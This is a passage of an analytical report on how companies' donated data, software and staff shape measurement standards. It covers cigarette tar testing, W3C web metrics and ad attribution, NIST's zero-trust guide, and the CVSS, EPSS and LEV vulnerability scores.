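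Competition between cigarette makers exposed the problem with machine testing but didn't fix it. In the 1980s Philip Morris complained that BAT's Barclay brand, marketed as a 1-milligram cigarette, delivered about 5 milligrams when smokers' lips closed the air channels in its filter. BAT replied that all ventilated cigarettes deliver more to people than to machines. In 1989 the two companies agreed that CORESTA would develop a new test for filters like Barclay's without changing the measurements for conventional ones. The existing test made both companies look better, so neither had a reason to attack it, even though each had a reason to attack the other's filter.

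The World Health Organization (WHO) later published a different method through its own laboratory network, TobLabNet. WHO's *Standard operating procedure for intense smoking of cigarettes* follows an approach Canada had already used, in which the machine takes a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds with the ventilation holes fully blocked. The machine draws 110 millilitres of smoke a minute instead of 35.

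The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, used the WHO method to test all the filter cigarettes sold in the Netherlands. RIVM's *What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?* (2023) compares the results with the ISO figures that manufacturers and importers had declared to the European Union. Tar was 1.7 to 17 times higher than declared, nicotine 1.2 to 11 times higher and carbon monoxide 2 to 15 times higher. Every brand exceeded the legal limits for tar and carbon monoxide.

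| Brand | Declared tar, ISO method (mg) | Tar, WHO method (mg) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro Prime | 1 | 17 | 17 |
| Karelia S Crème | 3 | 30 | 10 |
| Marlboro Gold | 8 | 22 | 2.8 |
| Marlboro Red | 10 | 28 | 2.8 |
| Gauloises Brunes | 10 | 17 | 1.7 |

These figures also show that comparisons between cigarettes depend on the test conditions. By the declared figures, Karelia S Crème has less than a third of the tar in Gauloises Brunes, whereas by the WHO method it has nearly twice as much. This weakens the usual defence of the ISO method, given by Baker, that the yields were meant only to compare cigarettes under identical conditions, not to predict what a person inhales.

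The WHO method doesn't simply correct the ISO method either. *Revising the machine smoking regime for cigarette emissions* (Hammond, Wiebel and colleagues, 2007) examined results for 238 Canadian brands and concluded that no alternative regime, including the Canadian one, represented smokers better or predicted their exposure better. Machines don't reproduce the way people change how they smoke from one brand to another. The researchers advised regulators to take the numbers off cigarette packets while research on better methods continued. The evidence therefore shows that the ISO method's figures were too low, but not that independent laboratories had found the right ones.

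Regulators were slow to act on these results. Dutch anti-smoking groups went to court in 2018, after RIVM's earlier tests. In February 2022 the EU's Court of Justice found that the EU had never formally published the ISO method in its rule book, but the court left the consequences to national courts (DutchNews.nl, *Anti-tobacco campaigners welcome EU court ruling on tar checks*, 2022). That November, judges in Rotterdam gave the Dutch product safety authority six weeks to start enforcing the limits properly (DutchNews.nl, *Cigarette testing method may downplay tar, nicotine content, court rules*, 2022). They reasoned that the EU had written the ISO method into law without properly considering that smokers cover part of the filter (Court of Justice of the EU, 2026). The ruling went to appeal, where one issue has been whether the campaigners had been able to read the ISO standards.

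CORESTA remained influential. *Apples to apples* (Tobacco Reporter, 2019) reports that ISO started from a CORESTA method and appointed a BAT scientist as project leader when it wrote its first standard for generating e-cigarette aerosol. In 2018 ISO also published its own intense smoking regime, with 55-millilitre puffs and blocked ventilation holes.

### Why the results differed

Shared data and blind tests explain part of the difference. 3GPP's members can recalculate the channel formulas, and a laboratory testing EVS codecs could not tell which company its results would help. But neither safeguard would have fixed the ISO cigarette method, because the fault lay in the conditions it specified, which left the filter's ventilation holes uncovered. Laboratories around the world could run the method with blinded technicians and agree on the results, but checks on the results don't reveal this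 kind of fault.

Opposing interests inside the committee probably mattered more. 3GPP faced a problem similar to that of cigarette ventilation holes, because people's hands cover the antennas in their phones. Its older models reduced the signal equally at every antenna, which is not how a hand blocks a phone. The 2025 update added an optional model in which 90% of phones have some antennas blocked by a hand or head, and Poddar and colleagues describe the simulations and measurements behind it. Operators have a reason to want realistic conditions, because their networks have to work for people holding phones. Smokers and health agencies would also have gained from realistic conditions, but few of them took part in the tobacco committee.

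In Australia, a cancer charity built its own system for measuring and publicising cigarette yields, and low-tar brands came to dominate the market. But the manufacturers knew more than the charity about how smokers adjust to weaker cigarettes, and could redesign their products around the test. Owning a laboratory was not enough to make up for this disadvantage. A consortium that buys its own equipment would have the same weakness if only its corporate members understood how a product behaves outside the test.

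The contrast between mobile phones and cigarettes may also be partly due to which records have become public. Lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' private letters, so historians can read what Philip Morris hoped to get from a smoking method. Nobody has a comparable archive for the companies that supplied 3GPP's channel data or listening rooms. Their submissions show what they measured, but not whether they withheld other measurements.

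## Browser software and usage data at the W3C

Testing a new web standard takes a web browser, and few companies make one. A browser maker can build a measurement method into its own product, collect results from its users and bring the working method to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Google, which makes Chrome, has done this with two methods. Its method for timing how fast pages load spread to every major browser, but not its method for measuring whether advertisements work, and Google is now drafting a successor to the second with Mozilla and Meta.

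### How a web standard advances

Companies, universities, charities and government bodies join the W3C as paying members. In April 2026 a small Indian company paid $1,905 a year, a US non-profit $7,900 and a large French company €59,500, according to W3C's *Membership Fees*. Most participants in the groups that write standards represent a member organisation, while people at the IETF formally speak for themselves. Groups try to reach consensus, and if they can't, each member has one vote.

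Only a working group can write a W3C Recommendation, the consortium's name for a finished standard. Members, W3C staff and invited experts can join a working group. Its editors write the text, and most of them work for members. New ideas often start in community groups, which anyone can join.

A draft also needs working software. Under W3C (2023), staff check whether each feature has independent implementations that work together, whether anyone other than the draft's authors has built one, and whether the public can use them. Staff may approve a draft with minimal evidence if they have a compelling reason and explain it to the members. W3C (2025) removed a stage from the process but kept the qualifications for a Recommendation.

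These rules limit what one contributor can achieve. Google could pay all the editors of a standard, but it can't add the feature the standard describes to Apple's browser. A rival browser maker can therefore hold up a standard by leaving the feature out of its own browser, without arguing or voting against it.

### Who takes part

According to *Who shapes Web standards?*, Google had 693 people in W3C groups in July 2024. That was 7.8% of all participants and about three times as many as Microsoft had. The four organisations with the most representatives were all major browser makers. Companies with more than 250 employees supplied 69% of members' representatives.

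Participation is more concentrated in the groups that only members, staff and invited experts can join than in the open groups. Their Gini indices were 0.68 and 0.44 respectively, where 0 means that every organisation sends the same number of people and 1 that a single organisation sends them all. The membership fee may explain part of the gap by discouraging small organisations. The browser makers Google, Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla all put most of their effort into the same cluster of groups, which work on core web technology, advertising and privacy.

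Different companies were the most active on W3C mailing lists two decades ago. *The WebStand Project* (2010) analysed 20,697 emails that 2,923 people sent to W3C lists between April 2002 and April 2006, and found that IBM, Microsoft and Oracle were the most active. *Gouverner la standardisation par les changements d'arene. Le cas du XML* (2009), a French study of eight mailing lists on the data format XML, found that the same three companies and Sun Microsystems were very active. It also reports that public researchers have to find time for W3C work on top of their research.

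Like attendance figures elsewhere, these counts measure presence but not influence. But the change of leaders suggests that companies invest where they have products to sell, since IBM and Oracle had a large business in the data software that XML affected.

### Staff on loan and the tests they built

Members can also lend employees to the W3C itself. According to W3C's *Fellows program*, the employer keeps paying the Fellow's salary while the Fellow typically spends about 80% of their time on W3C work for 18 to 24 months. At the $250,000 a year assumed earlier, the donated time is worth $300,000 to $400,000. Fellows have the same access to internal communications as the W3C's paid staff.

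The W3C lists 40 past Fellows and one current Fellow, from the French research institute Inria. The past Fellows' employers include HP, Ericsson, Panasonic and Facebook, but not Google, Apple, Microsoft or Mozilla. The largest browser makers seem to have had little need for the Fellows program.

Facebook's loan of Tobie Langel to the W3C had the most direct effect on measurement. In 2013 the company paid his salary and expenses while he worked full time on testing. Working groups had written separate test suites of uneven quality. The W3C's *Testing the Open Web Platform* describes Langel's plan to move them into one public repository, simplify the review of new tests and publish the results for each browser. Adobe had spent two years organising volunteers to write tests, and the W3C took over that community and its name.

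Web Platform Tests is a shared collection of tests that browser makers now run on their own products. W3C's *The web-platform-tests Project* (2017) describes how companies added to it. Engineers first built the automatic test runner for Mozilla's products. From 2016 the project ran each new test ten times in Firefox and Chrome to catch unreliable ones, and in 2017 it added Edge and Safari. That year the Chromium project, which develops the open-source software behind Chrome, adopted the collection as its main shared test suite.

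A browser maker that writes many of the tests could settle points that the specification leaves vague, because a browser that behaves differently would then fail them. Facebook had little reason to do this, since it ran websites and had no browser engine (the software that turns a page's code into what the user sees) to favour. It therefore gained most if all browsers behaved alike.

The W3C's history of the project doesn't count tests by company, but its public repository records who submitted each one. A researcher could find tests that some browsers failed when the tests were first added, and check whether the browser made by the submitter's employer usually passed. A high pass rate would not prove bias, since engineers often write a test after adding the feature to their browser, but the researcher could then look at the tests that rivals had disputed.

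### Timing a web page

Largest Contentful Paint (LCP) is the time from when a page starts loading until its largest image or block of text appears on the screen. Interaction to Next Paint (INP) is roughly the longest time the page takes to show a response to a click, tap or key press during a visit.

One alternative was First Contentful Paint (FCP), the time until any text or image appears. The choice between FCP and LCP can change which page looks faster. If page A shows a menu after 0.5 seconds and its main photograph after 4 seconds, while page B shows everything after 2 seconds, page A is faster by FCP but slower by LCP.

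Google added LCP to Chrome in September 2019. In 2020 it announced the Core Web Vitals, a set of three measures of loading speed, responsiveness and visual stability (DebugBear, *2025 in web performance*, 2025). In 2024 INP replaced First Input Delay, another Google measure, which covered only the wait before the browser began to handle a visitor's first action. Google could revise the set without W3C agreement because the set was its own programme.

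Chrome's software and users gave the metrics a large head start. Google publishes the results from eligible Chrome users as the Chrome User Experience Report and uses the same data in its free tools for website owners. A company that preferred another metric would have needed its own browser, or access to someone else's, to collect comparable data.

Google also uses LCP as a signal when it ranks search results, as Search Engine Journal's *Apple Safari Update Enables Tracking Two Core Web Vitals Metrics* notes. The ranking signal was not a contribution to the W3C, but it gave website owners a reason to care about their LCP scores whatever the W3C decided. This makes the effect of Google's software and data hard to separate from that of its search engine.

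The other browser makers followed slowly.

| Browser | First release with LCP |
|---|---|
| Chrome | September 2019 |
| Edge | January 2020 |
| Firefox | January 2024 |
| Safari | December 2025 |

In November 2025, Web Platform DX's *Largest contentful paint (LCP)* still listed Safari as the only major browser whose lack of support kept LCP from being labelled as working in all major browsers. Safari 26.2 added that support on 12 December, along with the support needed for Interaction to Next Paint (INP). The third Core Web Vital, which measures how much a page's content shifts, still worked only in Chrome and other Chromium-based browsers.

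Apple's delay did little to stop websites from using LCP. Every major browser already supported FCP, according to DebugBear's *Browser support for Core Web Vitals*, so website owners could use it to compare visitors across browsers. Many still adopted LCP, which Google promoted, although they could not collect it from Safari users or from anyone on an iPhone, where all browsers had to use Apple's engine.

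The adoption of Largest Contentful Paint (LCP) looks like a case of a firm shaping a standard by contributing working software, but LCP may also be the better measure. A page can get a good First Contentful Paint (FCP) score by quickly showing a menu while the reader waits for the article. The adoption dates don't show whether websites would have chosen LCP if Apple or a university had proposed it.

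Google's competitors had more influence over the details. Chrome measures LCP up to the moment the pixels reach the screen, whereas Firefox and Safari stop slightly earlier, when the browser finishes its own drawing work. web.dev's *LCP and INP are now Baseline Newly available* (2025), a post on Google's site for developers, puts the difference at a few milliseconds and says that the Chrome team will also report the earlier time, so that site owners can compare the same measurement across browsers. It adds that the other browsers' work exposed points in the definitions that needed clarifying.

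### Measuring advertisements without tracking people

Advertisers want to know whether an advertisement led to a sale. Matching advertisements with sales is called attribution. The two usually happen on different sites, so companies have linked them with third-party cookies, small files that let an outside company recognise the same browser on many sites. A more private option is for the browser to do the matching itself and release only limited results.

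Browser makers had proposed several ways to measure ads while protecting privacy by early 2022, when a W3C community group on private advertising first met. Apple had built a method called Private Click Measurement into Safari. Google was developing the Attribution Reporting API (an interface that lets one program use another) as part of Privacy Sandbox, its project to replace third-party cookies. Mozilla and Meta proposed Interoperable Private Attribution, which could also link a person's activity across devices and browsers, according to AdExchanger's *Mozilla and Facebook submit yet another privacy ad tech proposal*.

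Google put the most visible effort into its own design. *Attribution Reporting*, a draft specification from the W3C community group WICG, lists seven editors, all from Google. It was not on the path to becoming a W3C standard. Chrome and Microsoft's Edge both supported the interface.

On 17 October 2025 Google announced that it would retire the Attribution Reporting API along with most of Privacy Sandbox, citing "low levels of adoption" (PPC Land, *Chrome kills most Privacy Sandbox technologies after adoption fails*). In November, *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Lin, 2025) gave the Chrome team's reasons for dropping the API. Google had decided to keep third-party cookies, so advertisers could keep measuring sales as before, and most other browser engines had shown no interest in the API.

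Rivals' refusal was therefore only part of the cause. If Google had removed the cookies, advertisers might have adopted its method in Chrome even without support from Apple and Mozilla, much as website owners adopted LCP. Nobody had submitted the design as a prospective standard, so the W3C did not vote it down.

Google also found the method hard to withdraw. About 20% of page loads in Chrome used the API, because a few advertising companies had included it in scripts that run on many sites. Chromium's reviewers agreed that Google could start phasing out the API, but declined to approve its removal until Lin's team showed that usage had fallen. Lin had planned to remove it in Chrome 150, due in July 2026.

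### The W3C's replacement

Google now supports a shared design at the W3C and says that feedback from companies that used its old API will inform the work (Google's *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*). The W3C's Private Advertising Technology Working Group published the first draft in 2025 as *Privacy-Preserving Attribution*, a name Mozilla had used for a Firefox trial the year before. The 10 September 2026 draft, W3C's *Attribution Level 1*, has two editors each from Google, Mozilla and Meta.

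Suppose someone sees an advertisement for shoes on a news site, and the browser stores a record of it. A week later, the person buys a pair. The shop requests a report from the browser, which looks for matching advertisements, divides the value of the sale among them and encrypts the result. The shop gets a valid report even if there was no match, so it can't learn from a single report whether the buyer saw the advertisement. An outside service then sums many reports, adds random noise and returns only the totals, such as the number of sales that followed advertisements on each site.

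The noise protects individuals but affects small advertisers more. If it has a standard deviation of 10 sales, that is 0.1% of the total for a company with 10,000 recorded sales but 20% for a shop with 50. The draft adds noise once to each total rather than to every browser's report, because adding that much noise to each of 10,000 reports would produce a combined standard deviation of 1,000 sales.

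No company got its original design. The draft measures activity only within a single browser, so Mozilla and Meta have given up, at least for now, linking activity across devices, a main attraction of their proposal. The draft also produces only aggregate reports, while Google's API could send limited reports about individual events.

People who follow the work disagree about how much of Google's design survives in the W3C's draft. In Digiday's *W3C Attribution API prompts debate over the future of web measurement*, the consultant Don Marti argues that the draft closely resembles the API that Google retired. Aram Zucker-Scharff of *The Washington Post*, who co-chairs the working group, replies that the W3C's work began before Privacy Sandbox. Both can be right, because most designs of this kind need the browser to store advertisements and release restricted reports. Tracing the text back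 through the public drafts would give better evidence of Google's influence than a general resemblance does.

In Digiday's *Fears of Big Tech bias underpin debates around W3C’s Attribution API*, Marti also says that the method is biased against publishers and towards search, social media and app stores, which matter most to Google, Meta and Apple. For example, if someone who has already decided to buy a kettle searches for one and clicks on an advertisement, attribution credits the advertisement with a sale that would have happened anyway.

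The editors accept much of this. They warn in their draft that attribution can give a false impression of an advertisement's effect, and they recommend randomised trials, in which some people don't see the advertisement. They add, however, that browsers have no way to keep a person in the same trial group across sites. Cookies produce the same bias, but making attribution a standard browser feature while trials remain difficult would give a lasting advantage to companies that show advertisements just before a purchase.

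Editing takes time that smaller organisations may not have. W3C's *Private Advertising Technology Working Group Charter* (2024) expects editors, chairs and test leads to give half a day a week, or about $25,000 of labour a year at the rate assumed earlier. That is more than three times a US non-profit's W3C membership fee. The charter sets no minimum time for other participants, and anyone can comment on the public drafts, but an organisation that relies on comments has to persuade the editors or the rest of the working group to make a change.

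### Who can say no

Only a company with a browser can withhold an implementation, so publishers, advertising firms and privacy groups have to use formal objections, which the W3C must consider before it goes ahead. A member objected to the advertising group's charter in 2022 because of the risk to competition (W3C's *Formal Objection (charter review 2022)*), and another objection in 2023 argued that the W3C should not create the group (W3C's *Formal Objection (charter review 2023)*). The council that rules on objections left the decision to the W3C's chief executive (W3C), and the group started work in November 2024, two years after the first review.

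Google had more success as an objector in 2019. It cast the only vote against a new charter that would have let the W3C's privacy group block projects that harmed users' privacy, according to IT Pro's *Google ‘protecting ad revenue’ by blocking privacy standards*. Twenty-four members voted in favour, but the proposal went back for revision. Two cases can't show that the W3C gives Google's objections more weight, particularly since the W3C changed its procedure for objections in between. But the 2019 vote shows that a large contributor can use the W3C's preference for consensus as well as its own staff and software.

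Requiring a second implementation protects against a single dominant company only if the W3C enforces the requirement. The advertising group's charter calls for at least two potential implementers to express interest before the group adds a feature, but a company can express interest without building anything. The group also plans to stop at Candidate Recommendation, the stage before a finished standard. Under the 2023 rules, a group at that stage had to explain how it would demonstrate working implementations but did not need to have them yet.

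Anyone can use Chromium, so a second company can ship a feature that Google wrote. LCP was available in Google and Microsoft products within about four months, but both ran on Chromium, and a browser with a different engine did not add it for more than four years. W3C's wiki page *Implementation* notes that disagreements about what counts as an implementation have led to formal objections.

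## Donated products, engineers and data in NIST's cybersecurity work

NIST's cybersecurity staff rely on companies' products, engineers and data. How much a company can shape a measurement through these contributions depends on whether they are used in an example or in a score.

The Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's best-known work in this field, gives companies little chance to shape a measurement because it is a voluntary list of results that an organisation should achieve to manage its security risks. President Obama ordered it in February 2013. NIST asked the public for information, held a series of workshops, released a preliminary version for comment and published version 1.0 in February 2014. It repeated this process before releasing version 2.0 in February 2024.

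Companies mainly contributed their employees' time to write comments and attend the workshops. One of the outcomes in version 2.0 of the framework is that an organisation manages the identities and credentials of its authorised users. The framework doesn't say how to test this, how many forgotten accounts are acceptable or how to score the result. A company that sells login software could ask NIST to add an outcome that its product helps to achieve, but it couldn't obtain a test that favours its product, because the framework contains no tests. NIST published comments on its drafts, so a researcher could trace changes in the text to whoever asked for them, as with the Zero Drafts.

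### Lent products at the Center of Excellence

NIST set up the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence in 2012, with the state of Maryland and Montgomery County, to show organisations how to put security guidance into practice. The Center publishes a notice in the *Federal Register* that describes a security problem and invites companies to offer products or expertise. Companies with a suitable offer sign a CRADA, the same kind of contract that members of the AI consortium sign. Their engineers then help install the products in the Center's laboratory, and NIST publishes a practice guide with parts lists and configuration details that readers can copy.

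The Center's guide to "zero trust" is a large example. A zero-trust system checks every request, including who is asking, whether their device is secure and how sensitive the data are, whereas many older networks trust any device already inside them. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes how 24 technology companies helped the Center build 19 working examples. The laboratory simulated four businesses, a branch office and a coffee shop.

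The companies gave a lot of labour as well as software. Of the guide's 95 named authors, 78 worked for the companies that lent products, five for NIST, and ten for MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The list doesn't show who wrote which part. NIST had set out the principles of zero trust in an earlier document, so the companies did not decide what the term meant.

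By taking part, the firms decided which products readers would see. The guide lists the suppliers for each of the 19 builds, and some suppliers appear far more often than others.

| Lender | Main contribution | Builds that used it |
|---|---|---|
| DigiCert | Digital certificates | 19 |
| Mandiant | Software that imitates attacks | 19 |
| Tenable | Scanning for weaknesses | 19 |
| IBM | Security monitoring | 14 |
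| Okta | Login and identity checks | 10 |
| Microsoft | Identity, device and cloud management | 5 |
| Appgate | Control of network access | 1 |
| Trellix | None listed in any build | 0 |

These differences don't show that NIST favoured anyone. The Center chose products that already worked together without custom software, so a company whose products connected to many others could appear in many builds. This rule probably helps established suppliers, since other firms have more reason to make their products compatible with a popular one. When companies offered overlapping products, the Center tried to show each of them or asked the companies to work out a solution.

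If no firm lent a suitable product, an example build could lack a function. One build used Zscaler software to decide who could access which resources, but no participant had an endpoint-protection product (software that defends individual computers) that could connect to it. The build therefore couldn't automatically repair a faulty device. It also couldn't calculate how far to trust a given request, because no participant offered a compatible product for doing so. Borchert and colleagues explain both gaps and advise readers to choose products that can be integrated.

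They were also willing to report weaknesses in the lenders' products. In a build that combined Microsoft and Forescout software, Forescout's system could receive information about an unsafe device from Microsoft's but couldn't send its own warnings back, so Microsoft's login system might not block a device that Forescout had flagged. They would probably have left this out if they had been writing to please the lenders.

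The larger advantage goes to lenders as a group. Every build relies on lenders' products to make its access decisions, and the guide suggests that readers start with the builds closest to what they already own. An organisation that uses products from CrowdStrike, a large security company that was not among the 24, would have to work out for itself how to fit them in. An organisation that wants to use only free software would have a similar problem. The guide allows substitutions, but readers who make them would lose the benefit of a tested combination.

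#### Testing the builds

The guide's demonstrations are the closest it comes to measurement. The Center defined 57 scenarios, such as a thief using a stolen password or a laptop falling out of compliance during a session, and the expected result of each. Staff ran some scenarios by hand and others with software. They ran fewer on the early builds than on the later ones, partly because NIST had limited the first designs to what an organisation with older equipment could manage.

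Much of the automated checking used Mandiant's attack-imitating software. This created a potential conflict of interest because Mandiant belongs to Google, whose product made the access-control decisions in one of the builds. The project team limited the problem by controlling the tests through a separate channel, and readers could see the expected results. NIST picks winners in its cryptography competitions, but the Center's guide presents 19 alternatives side by side without ranking them, so Mandiant's software could not bias a ranking.

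NIST states that the Center "does not certify, validate, or endorse products or services", and that the products it names are not necessarily the best available. Firms that lend products can still benefit from the association. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, F5's announcement of the draft guide, quotes the company's vice president of public-sector sales, who was "honored" to take part. VMware (2022) publicised its own CRADA when a draft came out. The AI consortium's amended agreement is stricter, since it limits members to a fixed statement about their role. A government buyer might read a company's presence in a NIST guide as approval despite the disclaimer, though that would influence purchases rather than a measurement method.

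### Scoring how bad a flaw is

Security teams need measurements because they can't fix every software flaw. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, cite research in which companies fixed only about 15.5% of their open flaws in a month. Two scoring systems help teams choose which flaws to fix, and each depends on contributions in a different way.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. An advisory council to the US government published the first version in 2005. It chose the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, to maintain the system, and its volunteers have written the later versions. NIST publishes scores in its National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known flaws.

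To score a flaw, an analyst answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether they need a password and how much damage they could do. A formula converts the answers into a number. Under version 3.1, a flaw that gives a remote attacker complete control without a password scores 9.8. The same flaw scores 6.8 if the attacker needs physical access to the machine. The committee chose the weights behind that three-point gap, so a company that wanted a different gap would have to send people to argue for it, much as it would at 3GPP or the IETF.

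In a 2022 post for CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, Jonathan Spring argued that the answers used to calculate a CVSS score are only rankings, so nothing justifies combining them mathematically. CVSS scores also don't measure how likely an attack is. Jacobs and colleagues estimate that attackers exploit about 5% of known flaws, so most flaws with high severity scores never cause trouble.

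### Predicting attacks with donated data

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Researchers proposed it in 2019, and FIRST set up a working group for it in 2020. EPSS scores and severity ratings can disagree sharply. Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching, more precision* suggests that a flaw of medium severity with an EPSS score of 0.7 may deserve attention before a severe flaw that attackers are very unlikely to use.

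EPSS is a machine-learning model trained on the characteristics of past flaws and records of which ones attackers exploited. It scores every published flaw each day. Most of the characteristics are public, including the CVSS answers, the affected company, the wording of the description and whether anyone has released code for an attack. The attack records are not public, and *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), the original proposal, describes such data as closely guarded.

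Security companies hold these records because they run sensors on their customers' networks. According to CERT/CC, version 2 of EPSS, released in 2022, relied on data from AlienVault and Fortinet. Version 3 added GreyNoise and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, in 2023. Cyentia's *Why does EPSS score some CVEs on the KEV so low?*, which uses data from September 2023, also names Cisco, Efflux and F5. In the same piece, Cyentia, a research firm that helped develop the model, says EPSS collects no attack records itself. JupiterOne's *EPSS Exploration Of Exploits*, a report on the model's performance, thanks the data partners by name and says EPSS "would be nothing without their contributions".

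Cisco and F5 also lent products for the zero-trust guide, and this affected which examples readers saw. In EPSS, their data help determine the score of every flaw, including flaws in other companies' products. Readers of the guide can ignore examples that don't suit them, but security teams that use EPSS can't remove the sensor data's influence on the score.

#### What the sensors count as an attack

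EPSS counts a flaw as exploited when a donor's sensor recognises an attempt to use it. The attempt doesn't have to succeed, and the target doesn't have to contain the flaw. Most sensors recognise attacks by matching traffic against known patterns, called signatures. CERT/CC estimated in 2022 that only about 10% of catalogued flaws had a signature. Attackers could therefore use the other 90% without EPSS recording it.

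Uneven sensor coverage can affect scores. Suppose attackers exploit 50 of 1,000 flaws in office software and 50 of 1,000 flaws in hospital equipment. The donors' sensors are mostly in offices, so they record 40 of the office cases and only two of the hospital ones. A model trained on these records would give office flaws an average score of 0.04 and hospital flaws 0.002, although the true risk is 0.05 for both. F5 Labs, the company's research arm, says more generally that a characteristic gets a high weight when it appears more often among the exploited flaws in the training data.

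Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that the sensors are biased towards attacks that arrive over a network, and are less suited to detecting attacks on cars, medical devices and industrial equipment. They still think the data represent mass attacks on internet-facing systems reasonably well. Spring reported in the CERT/CC post that EPSS often gave low scores to flaws in connected devices even when attackers were known to be exploiting those flaws. He guessed that the scores fitted midsize commercial offices in North America best, because he expected the two original donors to have most of their customers there.

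EPSS counts a flaw as exploited on a given day if any donor saw an attempt, so a company that left out attacks on its own products would gain nothing if another donor recorded them. This safeguard matters because the affected company's name is one of the model's inputs, and Cisco, a donor, had 5,766 flaws in the version 3 data. The same rule makes it easier for a single donor to raise scores, since one false alarm is enough to mark a flaw as exploited. These possibilities follow from the design and don't show that any donor has manipulated its data.

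#### Testing the score against the same sensors

Version 3 easily outperformed CVSS at finding flaws that attackers would exploit. Jacobs and colleagues compared two strategies using attacks from December 2022.

| Strategy | Share of exploited flaws it covered | Share of all flaws a team would have to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 82.1% | 58.1% |
| Fix everything with an EPSS score of 0.088 or more | 82% | 7.3% |

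The EPSS strategy required a team to fix just under 14,000 flaws, compared with about 110,000 for CVSS. But the test counted a flaw as exploited only if the donors' sensors had detected an attempt. The researchers trained the model on earlier months and tested it on later attacks, but both sets of data came from the same sensors. A model that had learned which attacks the sensors miss would do better on this test than in a hospital.

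The gap between the two strategies is probably too large for the sensors' biases to explain most of it. CVSS was also a weak baseline, since it measures severity, and its own committee advises against ranking flaws by the base score alone. The same test is less reliable for judging the list of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). That list covered only 5.9% of the flaws that the sensors detected under attack in December 2022, but CISA can add flaws that the donors' sensors miss, and it includes only those that matter to US government systems or critical infrastructure.

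### Who controls the model

More than 170 people had joined the EPSS working group by 2023. These volunteers changed what the model measures without donating any data. Version 1 predicted attacks in the first year after a flaw became public. Members with practical experience said this didn't match how companies schedule repairs, so the developers switched to a 30-day window.

Their influence did not extend to the model's internal workings. Spring, a member since the group began, wrote in the CERT/CC post that the group had no formal votes and that members generally couldn't see the code or the data. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) reports that FIRST still does not share them, although the developers have published their general techniques. Companies might refuse to donate attack records that everyone could read, so the data may be available to the developers only if it stays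 secret.

Outsiders also can't measure each donor's influence on EPSS, because only people with access to its data can retrain the model without Fortinet's or Cisco's records. Those people could publish the resulting change in scores without revealing the records. By contrast, anyone can remove one company's points from 3GPP's channel-model spreadsheet and refit the formulas. On a scale where 1 is perfect, EPSS's performance rose from 0.429 in version 2 to 0.779 in version 3, but the developers added donors, introduced new variables and tuned the model more carefully at the same time, so the improvement can't be used to isolate any donor's influence.

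FIRST described EPSS in 2022 as the work of volunteers. The company Empirical Security reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that it now provides the training, infrastructure and expertise behind the model, while the FIRST group remains the main forum for discussion. Version 5, which the company scheduled for release on 15 June 2026, scored 0.633 on a test where version 4 scored 0.514.

The daily EPSS scores are free, but Empirical Security's *EPSS Model* advertises hourly updates and support for older versions as a paid service. The company also sells a model called Foundation, which adds live records of attacks. Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation* calls EPSS "the floor" and says EPSS does not use those records because it is trained on donated data. The company therefore benefits if the free score is good enough to attract customers but still leaves them a reason to pay for more.

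The maintainers have a technical reason for keeping past attacks out of the free model's inputs, and it seems to have little to do with sales. The model learns from attack records, but it doesn't check whether a flaw has already been attacked when scoring it. When the maintainers tried adding this information, they found that the model gave low scores to any flaw without a recorded attack, so it was better at recognising old attacks but worse at anticipating new ones. Outsiders can't rerun that experiment, so they have to trust the maintainers' account.

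Spring warned that a few key members could also stop contributing or start charging FIRST for their contributions, and suggested that more donors would make the system sturdier. Losing these contributions or having to pay for them would now affect many users, since 111 security products had incorporated EPSS scores by January 2025, and Empirical Security's list of users includes Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

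### NIST's metric for past attacks

In May 2025 NIST published *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring 2025), which proposes a metric, built on EPSS, that estimates the probability that somebody has already exploited a flaw. Peter Mell worked at NIST, and Jonathan Spring, the critic of EPSS, had moved to CISA. They wanted to estimate how many flaws are missing from lists like CISA's, and to correct EPSS scores that are too low for flaws that attackers have already used.

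The metric, called LEV, divides the time since a flaw received its first EPSS score into 30-day periods. If p₁ is the EPSS score on the first day of the first period, p₂ the score on the first day of the next, and so on, then

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁w₁)(1 − p₂w₂) … (1 − pₙwₙ)

where w is 1 for a full period and the number of days divided by 30 for a last period that is incomplete. Each bracket is the chance that nobody exploited the flaw during that period. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance that nobody has exploited it at all, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that somebody has.

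Suppose a flaw has had EPSS scores for 75 days, and its scores at the start of the three periods were 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10. The last period has run for only 15 of its 30 days, so its score counts for half, or 0.05. LEV is then 1 − (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95), or about 0.32. Small scores can add up over a longer time. In an example from Mell and Spring, a WordPress plugin flaw whose EPSS score was never above 0.16 on the dates used reached a LEV of 0.70 over 20 periods.

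#### What LEV takes from EPSS

Every probability in the LEV formula is an EPSS score. NIST's software also downloads the National Vulnerability Database and CISA's list, but only to identify the flaws and to compare results. Donors' data therefore affect LEV even though no donor gave NIST anything for it. If EPSS scores flaws in a type of hospital device near zero because the sensors can't detect attacks on it, their LEV scores will also be near zero.

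The formula can enlarge smaller errors. A flaw with a score of 0.05 in each of 20 full periods has a LEV of 64%. If a donor's departure cut those scores to 0.025, LEV would fall to 40%, so a drop of 2.5 percentage points in each monthly score would lower LEV by about 24 points.

Mell and Spring present the result as a lower bound. They argue that EPSS scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already exploited, since a successful attack makes further attacks more likely. But the formula multiplies a flaw's chances of escaping attack in each period, so each chance should be based on the risk to flaws that nobody has exploited yet. EPSS scores may be too high for those flaws.

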